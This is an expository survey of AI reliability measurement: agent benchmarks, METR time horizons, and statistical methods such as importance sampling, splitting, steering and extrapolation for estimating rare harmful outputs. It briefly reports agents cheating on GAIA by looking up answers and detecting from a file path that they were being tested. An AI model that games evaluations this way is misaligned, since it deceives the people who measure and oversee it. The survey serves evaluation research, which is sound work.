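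Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the results, listed the 15 agents with accuracies from 17 to 80 percent and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest were models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at least a generation behind the current best. The narrower range of reliability scores gives the conclusion less support than it seems to, because several robustness scores were already close to the maximum and left the overall score little room to rise. The two scales also can't be compared directly, since there is no natural way to equate a tenth of a point of reliability with ten percentage points of accuracy.

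The tracker also lists corrections. One replaces the preprint's formula for outcome consistency, which gave a zero to every task without a unanimous result. The new formula is also biased, because five runs often agree by luck, so an agent that flipped a coin on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. Princeton chose it to describe the runs observed, not to estimate a wider population. The team also closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers. A file held the answer alongside the question, agents had looked up answers on public websites with copies of the benchmark, and a file path revealed the benchmark's name and therefore that the agent was being tested.

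The consistency score rewards consistent failure, so an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score. The least accurate agent in the tracker solves 17 percent of the tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, since they want metrics independent of raw accuracy, and consistent failure does have some value when the owner can learn which tasks to give to a person. But the robustness ratios also reward consistent failure, so a weak agent can get a respectable overall score. Anyone choosing an agent should read consistency alongside accuracy, or use pass^k, which penalises both consistent and inconsistent failure.

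Keeping safety out of the overall average is the right choice, but it solves only part of the problem. The safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with low severity counted as 0.25 and high as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1 percent. This averaging obscures the rare catastrophes that the exclusion was meant to expose. The exclusion also means that the headline ranking does not reflect safety. The tracker's second-ranked agent breaks a rule in about 6 percent of tasks, while the third-ranked agent does so in about 1 percent, and its violations are milder. Rabanser and colleagues want safety to be a hard constraint, which would settle such cases, but whoever deploys the agent has to decide where to set the limit.

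### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, applies repeated testing to newer models and much simpler tasks. In one prompt, the model is given a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants with different names, order or layout but the same logic and difficulty. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without tools.

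Their main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that all 16 attempts succeed when the model tries each of a family's four prompts four times. For each prompt, they count the successes c in six runs and calculate C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). Six successes give 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. They multiply the four results to score each family, then average the scores over the 136 families. A family with 6, 6, 6 and 5 successes scores 0.33, one with 6, 6, 5 and 5 scores 0.11, and any family with three or fewer successes on a prompt scores 0.

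| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

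The top five models score 96 to 98 percent on single attempts and average 85.8 percent on family pass^4. All five score 100 percent on family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. Kelly and colleagues infer that the models fail mostly because they don't use their abilities reliably, and rarely because they lack them.

The table only partly supports that. A family's pass@4 reaches 100 percent once the model solves any one of its four prompts in three of six runs, even if it never solves the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 on individual prompts differ by less than half a point. Nearly all its failures come from about 11 prompts that it gets wrong every time, which makes it an agent A. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts with mixed results. Retrying or voting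 can help only with the mixed ones.

Different models also fail on the same prompts. In one family of four prompts about spatial positions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with failures on 78 of its 108 runs. The other three prompts produced 11 failures in total. Using one company's model to check another's would have helped little on that variant.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. Letting a model reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. When testers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic prompts, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision prompts. A reliability figure therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. Refusals also count as failures, and they lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than four points.

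These percentages don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the designers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel had failed it. Most of the 18 models, however, came out after the designers had finished collecting prompts. Human raters working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original prompts correctly. That figure is inflated because the designers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of four raters solved. No one asked the raters to answer all four prompts in a family four times each, so there is no human figure to compare with 92.4 percent.

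### Time horizons

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, summarises this with a time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. Length means the time a skilled person takes, not the time the agent takes. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires people to do software tasks and times them, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a logistic curve of success probability against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

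*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. By March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours at 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to distinguish it from a better model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

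METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer. They did worse on tasks that needed judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

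METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which is the sort of figure an employer would want. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a way to calculate one. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. A task is then a long series system, like the 20-step task in the opening section, and success decays like a radioactive substance:

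success probability = 2^(−t/T₅₀), so T_q = T₅₀ × ln(1/q) / ln 2,

where t is the length of the task and T_q is the horizon at success rate q. The 80% horizon comes out at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could do ten-minute tasks with 99 percent reliability.

The constant-hazard model doesn't fit GPT-5 well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. GPT-5's success rate falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard implies, so it fails more short tasks than predicted. The constant-hazard model puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at two minutes, while METR's logistic curve, extrapolated, puts it at about half a minute, and nobody has measured which is closer.

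The spread of results among tasks of similar length fits the half-life model less well. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed six times in a row on fewer than one task in ten. So GPT-5 resembles agent A more than the half-life model suggests, and much of what a time horizon measures is variation among the tasks.

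*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. It estimated from the data how difficulty grows with the time a task takes a human, and this method predicted held-out results better than METR's. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a ten-minute half-life would complete 87 percent of 2-minute tasks and 12.5 percent of 30-minute tasks. Under the reanalysis, it would do about equally well on both. The flat stretch also makes any horizon inside it imprecise, including GPT-5's 25 minutes, so one pair of figures is not enough to tell whether the hazard is constant.

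Ord's calculation is still a useful warning that a model with a 12-hour horizon cannot be left to do a day's work unchecked. But his formula for the 99% horizon is a guess, and the evidence from GPT-5 suggests that it overestimates that horizon.

### Successes that shouldn't count

An agent can also pass a task by cheating, as some did by looking up GAIA's answers online. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary. Without such checks, cheating raises every measure in this section, including pass^k, because an agent that has found a loophole can use it every time.

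### Error bars and clustered questions

As in zero-failure tests, repeated runs and reworded questions give less information than the same number of independent trials. GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8 percent on *Humanity's First Exam* comes from 3,264 runs. If those were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about half a point. Kelly and colleagues report 1.5 points, three times as much. They repeatedly resample whole families of related prompts, with replacement, and measure how much the average varies. By that margin, the 3,264 runs give about as much information as 370 independent ones.

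Running the same tasks more often doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. Suppose an agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and passes about 80 percent of τ-bench's 26 usable tasks. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, whether each task is run five times or five hundred, and only adding tasks would narrow it.

The width of the error bar should depend on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions the list is supposed to represent. For the fixed list, only run-to-run variation matters, and more runs reduce the uncertainty. For the wider population, the choice of questions adds its own uncertainty,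 which is usually the larger part. GPT-6.2 Astra gives nearly the same results every time, so its score on these 544 prompts is almost exact, and the 1.5 points describe how much the score might vary with other prompts of the same kind. A buyer nearly always wants the estimate for the wider population. NIST fits a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation comes from the difficulty of the questions.

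Neither interval accounts for errors in the human task times, which METR treats as known when calculating horizons, although some are experts' guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested. The trend is therefore more robust than any single horizon, but reliability claims depend on single horizons.

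### From benchmark rates to use

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those implied by OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from extrapolating well beyond the range in which METR trusted its own measurements, but even the 33-fold gap is large enough that the difference between tidy tasks and real ones could account for much of it.

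Models with the highest benchmark scores can still fall short on real work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of employees, including the two that top its benchmark index.

The remaining limit is the test's size. If a model passed every family in *Humanity's First Exam* without an error, its failure rate on such families could still be as high as about 2 percent under the 3/n rule. Companies that serve millions of users care about failures thousands of times rarer, which testers can find only by making them happen more often.

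## Estimating rare failures by making them more frequent

To measure a failure probability, and not only bound it from above, a tester has to see failures. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p, and the tester divides the number of failures by the number of runs, n. This estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives its relative error, which for small p is

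relative error ≈ 1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends only on how many failures the tester sees. Ten failures give a relative error of 32 percent, and a hundred give 10 percent. If a system fails once in a million runs, seeing a hundred failures takes about 100 million runs. If it fails once in a billion, it takes about 100 billion, a figure Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If each run lasted a second and the developer could do a thousand at once, the one-in-a-million measurement would take 28 hours and the one-in-a-billion measurement more than three years. Agents take longer to run, and at ten minutes a run even the one-in-a-million measurement would take nearly two years. Someone or something would also have to judge every run.

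Two older techniques avoid most of this work. In importance sampling, the tester changes the system so that it fails more often, then corrects for the change. In multilevel splitting, the tester leaves the system unchanged but does more runs on situations that are already close to failure.

### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that the original system produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered system does. Let F(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The original system's failure probability is

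μ = Σ p(y) F(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × F(y).

The second sum is an average over the outputs of the altered system. So the tester runs the altered system, gives each failure the weight p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs. This estimate is right on average if the altered system can produce every failure the original can.

A hypothetical agent that tidies folders can destroy a customer's file by misreading a file name or by running a clean-up script with the wrong setting. A tester alters the agent to make both mistakes common, then runs it 1,000 times.

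| Mistake | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight of each failure | Expected failures | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread name | 2 in a million | 20% | 0.00001 | 200 | 0.002 |
| Wrong setting | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 | 400 | 0.008 |

The weights add up to 0.010, and dividing that by the 1,000 runs gives 10 in a million, the correct total. The relative error is about 3 percent, which direct sampling would need 125 million runs to match.

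### Missed routes to failure

Suppose the tester alters the agent differently, so that it misreads names in 60 percent of runs but uses the wrong setting only once in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain about 600 misread names and no wrong settings. Each misread name has a weight of 0.0000033, so the estimate is 2 in a million, which is five times too low even though its apparent error is under 3 percent. About one batch in a hundred will contain a wrong setting, whose weight of 0.8 makes the estimate 80 times too high. These errors cancel out over many batches, but a tester usually has only one.

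Testers often check the weights with the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which equals the number of failures when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single failure dominates. In the sound test, the effective sample size is 556 out of 600 failures. In the misleading one it is 600 out of 600, a perfect score, because every failure in the batch is of the same kind. A low value therefore warns of trouble, but a high value doesn't rule it out. Yang and colleagues state this limit explicitly, since failures that the tester has never seen can't affect the calculation.

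Their formula for the error explains what the check leaves out:

n × (relative error)² = (1 − r)/r + D/r.

Here r is the share of altered runs that fail, and D measures how far the altered system's mix of failures departs from the original's. In the sound test, r is 0.6, D is 0.08 and the total is 0.8. In the misleading test, r is also 0.6, but the total is about 64,000, compared with 100,000 for direct sampling. The alteration therefore helps little in the misleading test, and an evaluator can't tell this from the batch.

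*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows that this also happens with real models when a tester alters them too strongly. In one case, the estimate was 283 times too low even though the altered model failed often. A single output that accounted for 99 percent of the estimate under a milder alteration never appeared in 1,024 runs under the stronger one.

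### Splitting runs that come close to failure

Multilevel splitting requires a score for how close a run is to failure, such as the gap between two cars. The tester sets a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to failure itself, L_K, and multiplies the chances of getting from each to the next:

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_K | L_(K−1)).

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a version that chooses the levels as it goes. The tester starts with a population of runs, sets a level that a fixed share of them reach, and discards the rest. The tester then copies the remaining runs to restore the population and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that drops a copy below the level. The process repeats with a higher level.

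If a tenth of the runs pass each level, six levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. With 5,400 independent runs at each level, or 32,400 in total, the relative error would be 10 percent. Direct sampling would need 100 million runs for the same error. Copies of the same survivor resemble each other, so the method needs more runs in practice. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 runs, compared with 10 million for direct sampling.

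Many AI failures have no obvious score for how close a run is to failing. Runs in which an agent hasn't deleted the database, for example, may all look alike. Yang and colleagues note that the ideal score would be the chance that a run will go on to fail, but at the start of a run that chance is the number the tester is trying to estimate. A poor score can also make testers miss some kinds of failure. If they score a car by its distance from the vehicle ahead, they will discard runs that were about to end in a side collision.

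Developers of self-driving cars used these ideas before language-model researchers did, because traffic simulators make it easy to alter a car's surroundings and measure near misses. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the simulated pedestrians and other cars to find the most likely ways to cause a crash. This method does not measure how often crashes occur. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained the simulated traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments, then used importance sampling to recover the ordinary crash rate. The accuracy of such an estimate is limited by the data on how often real drivers behave in the same ways.

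Splitting also works on partly written text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of answers at intervals, group them by how likely they seem to fail, and divide the next continuations evenly among the groups. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and four look dangerous. The tester runs 50 continuations of those four, each with a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008, and 50 of the other 96, each with a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192. If five of the dangerous continuations fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004. If the tester had instead finished each of the four dangerous answers once, with a one in ten chance of failure each time, probably none would have failed.

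All the text comes from the original model, so the estimate is right on average no matter how testers group the answers, though bad grouping makes it noisier. Testers can also reuse the same answers if they later change the definition of failure.

### Rare inputs to small models

Work on language models started with a narrower problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often random text would make a small model choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The model always chose its most probable token, so only the input was random. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

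To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that many runs, so the rarest "true" values are uncertain by about half. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling shifted the random text towards tokens that made the target more likely. They compared it with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability from its tail. The better version of extrapolation splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent, so 65,536 real runs produce 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the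 example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. ARC, the research group that ran the study, says in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that it remains more interested in extrapolation for this kind of reason.

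The methods often returned an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the results with a correction tuned on the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester in practice would not have those probabilities. They applied splitting to the internal states of the same kind of small model and found less bias than with recombination, which tends to overestimate. They don't conclude that splitting is always better. A safety auditor who worries more about underestimates than false alarms may prefer recombination.

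### Steering a model towards failure

Most later methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate what fraction of the model's varying answers to it are failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how many failures can be missed by testing only one answer per prompt. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, without random sampling, it complied harmfully with 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied harmfully at least once with 74 percent of them.

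Their estimator uses importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model. They compute the difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the copy writes, which makes harmful answers more common. They use a pilot on a tenth of the requests to choose how much of the difference to add, how much to blend in the original model, and after how many tokens to switch back to the original entirely.

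The blending and switching keep the weights from becoming extreme. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10 percent higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for probabilities that low, because 10,000 direct samples contain only one failure on average. The direct estimate therefore has a relative error of about 100 percent, compared with about 32 percent when the probability is one in 1,000. The evaluation also leaves out requests for which the direct samples contained no failures.

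### Extrapolating from a less safe version

A developer often has a less safe version of a model, such as the one from before the last round of safety training. Logit-path extrapolation, another method from 2026, blends the two versions' scores for each possible next token. Testers measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common. The logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the safer model, so they extend the line to that model to estimate its failure rate.

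Its developers reported needing up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling to separate the harmful requests that a 4-billion-parameter model never complied with in 100,000 runs from those it complied with at least once. This is an easier task than measuring a rate.

ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues propose, uses the same path but needs only one batch of judged answers. Let M be the model before safety training and N the model after it. For each possible next token, the altered model's probability p_α satisfies

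log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values reverse the effect of the safety training and go beyond M, to a model that fails more often still.

The tester first generates answers at a range of values of α without judging any of them, and measures how far each altered model has moved from M. From the shape of this curve, the tester picks a value α* just before the failure rate should start to level off. The next step is to generate and judge 1,024 answers at α*, which gives the failure rate there. The same answers also give the slope. For each failing answer, the token probabilities determine how quickly that answer becomes more likely as α rises, and the average over the failing answers estimates s, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimate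 at any other value β is then

P(β) = P(α*) × e^((β − α*)s).

For example, if 10 percent of answers fail at α = 4 and the rate falls tenfold with each step, M fails once in 100,000 times and N once in a million. An error in the slope has a larger effect the further the tester extrapolates. If the tester's slope is off by 5 percent, the estimate for N is off by a factor of 1.8, even if the line is straight.

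Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to write more secure code. One task was to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison took. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, which went down to a few in 100,000. Each direct count contained at least five failures. When both methods used the same number of judged answers, ALE was typically off by a factor of 1.35, and a line through four blends by a factor of 2.1. ALE reduces judging more than computing. On the short code expressions, it needed about 14,000 judged answers, compared with 56,000 for importance sampling with a pilot, but it generated 50,000 answers in total.

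In the tests on longer pieces of code, importance sampling, which reweights the altered model's failures, was usually more accurate than extrapolation when the altered model wrote nearly all the same faulty programs as the safer model. When it wrote different ones, importance sampling could be badly wrong. In one such case its estimate was 77 times too low, while ALE's was 31 percent too high. Extrapolation also made large errors, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues could measure the overlap between the two sets of programs only because they had direct counts, which a tester who needs an estimator doesn't have.

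The judge can also be wrong. For one task, every failure in two of the direct counts came from code that loaded files safely but didn't catch an error. The security test marked this code as a failure, even though the code didn't show the vulnerability the test was meant to detect. An estimator can match such a count exactly and still give the wrong rate of insecure code.

### Down to one in a billion

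Yang and colleagues go further than steering and train a copy of the model to fail. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely. If the failure is writing a certain word, the signal can be the probability of that word at each step. Each round of training raises the signal but penalises the copy for departing from the original's token probabilities. Without the penalty, the copy would fail in a few easy ways and miss the rest. The strength of the penalty depends on the effective sample size. After training, the tester draws new answers from the copy and weights them as usual.

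To check such small probabilities, Yang and colleagues mostly used harmless events whose true rates they could calculate, such as a particular token appearing in an answer of up to 50 tokens. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including those it doesn't choose. Adding up a token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of its chance of appearing, even from runs in which the token never appears. For the rarest events, this method gave the true rate to within about 1 percent.

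The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. For tokens with a chance between one in 10 million and one in 100 million of appearing in a 50-token answer from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 answers on average, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. The method used about 950 times less computation, including the training of the copy. However, an estimate only had to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability 95 percent of the time. With 128 answers, the margin was a factor of about 15, so if the estimate was one in a billion, the true probability could be anywhere from one in 68 million to one in 15 billion.

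The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When the answer had to contain three given tokens in any order, the largest saving in computation was elevenfold. For the four most common of these five events, the rarest of which happened once in 12,000 answers, direct sampling took less computation because training the copy used more than it saved.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). It makes random edits to a finished answer and accepts or rejects each one so that the text drifts towards the rare event. The method worked on moderately rare events but found no events rarer than about one in 100,000. Small edits can't easily turn one kind of failure into a completely different one.

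### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | Source of the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Weights and an exact description of the inputs | One to four layers | 4.3 billion direct runs |
| Steered models (Angell and colleagues) | Weights, safe and unsafe examples, a judge | Five open models, from 1 billion parameters up | 10,000 direct answers per prompt |
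| Logit-path extrapolation | A less safe version, both versions' token probabilities, a judge | 4 billion parameters | 100,000 direct answers per prompt |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Versions before and after safety training, both versions' token probabilities, a judge | 8 billion parameters | Direct counts with at least five failures |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, a signal to train on, a test for the failure | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Mostly calculated from token probabilities |

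Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a closed model unless its developer provides access to its weights or token probabilities. A certifier would have to obtain that access or rely on the developer's own estimates.

Researchers have checked estimates as low as one in a billion only for artificial events in small models. For harmful answers and insecure code, they have checked estimates against direct counts only down to about one in 100,000. All these tests used short texts from models far smaller than the leading ones, and none followed an agent through hours of work. Longer outputs require multiplying more token ratios together, and they can fail in more ways, so an estimate is more likely to miss some of those ways. For now, we can only guess whether these results extend to a leading model working as an agent.

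### One failure on one prompt

Apart from Wu and Hilton's, the estimators in the table answer a narrow question: how often does this model, given this prompt, fail in this particular way? The failure rate in use depends on all the prompts people send:

overall rate = Σ (share of uses with this prompt) × (failure rate on this prompt).

Small changes in wording can matter more than any error in the estimator. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to bypass the safeguards, and estimated the rate of harmful answers to each version. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 percent for the worst rephrasing. If one in 10,000 people used that rephrasing and the rest used the original, the first group would receive about 20 times as many harmful answers as everyone else combined.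 Forecasting failures across many prompts is a separate problem from measuring the rate on one.

Wang and colleagues try to estimate the failure rate for a whole population of users. They assume that a known fraction of users are trying to break the safeguards, and apply splitting with a score based on the internal states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens text for policy violations. When at least one user in 1,000 was hostile, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6 percent on average. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28 percent either way, so the test can't confirm that the estimates are that accurate. The method also needs labelled examples of successful attacks, and a new kind of attack may not resemble them.

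All these estimates cover only the failure the tester specified. For example, an estimate of how often an agent deletes a customer's files does not measure how often it emails them to a stranger.

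## Forecasting failure rates at deployment scale

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Even exact failure rates for the test prompts don't determine how often the model will fail in use, because most of the prompts people send aren't in the test. One way to forecast failures in use is to extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to the even riskier ones that would appear among billions. Another is to replay people's conversations with an earlier model and have the new model answer.

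### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river records. This works because the largest values from many different distributions tend to follow one of three general shapes, which engineers can extend beyond the record.

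Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to language models. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows a given behaviour. This gives more information than a single answer does, because it separates a query that works once in a thousand tries from one that practically never works. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest that n queries will contain. The forecast assumes that

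−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c),

where C and c are constants that the tester fits to the test results. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by the same amount. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who ran the 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure.

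To derive the power law, give each query with elicitation probability p a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If the highest scores follow the shape called the Gumbel distribution, the share S of queries above a high score falls by a constant factor for each extra point:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, so the top score rises linearly with log n. Undoing the two logarithms in the score turns this line into the power law, with c = −1/a. The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores.

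The theory allows two other shapes, and Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy. A model's training loss, which is the logarithm of a probability, falls as a power of the computing used in training, and drawing more queries to find the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

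For their main experiments, the researchers had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then measured how likely four models were to answer with a specific harmful sentence, or with a key word in it. Each forecast used a small sample of the queries, and a larger sample from the same pool stood in for deployment. The forecasts fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and for comparison the researchers also tried fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

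| Forecast | Queries tested | Queries in deployment | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100 | 10,000 to 90,000 | Factor of 22 to 180 | Factor of 130 to 590 |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | Factor of 16 to 29 | Factor of 110 to 340 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 100 | Whole pool | Factor of 7 | Factor of 2,000 |
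| Share of queries above a threshold | 1,000 | Whole pool | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | Factor of 14 to 23 | Factor of 200 to 490 |

A few large misses dominate these averages. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so the others must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. When the test had 900 queries and the deployment 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. Many of the probabilities were so small that missing by a large factor made no practical difference, and the average error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for forecasts based on the bell curve, so they usually overestimated the risk.

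The results were better in a smaller but more realistic experiment, which counted an answer as harmful if the key word appeared anywhere in it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that no deployment query would be riskier than the test queries. In some cases, a deployment query elicited harmful answers more than half the time although no test query had. The method forecast this in three out of four such cases.

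The chance of at least one failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is an 86 percent chance of at least one harmful answer.

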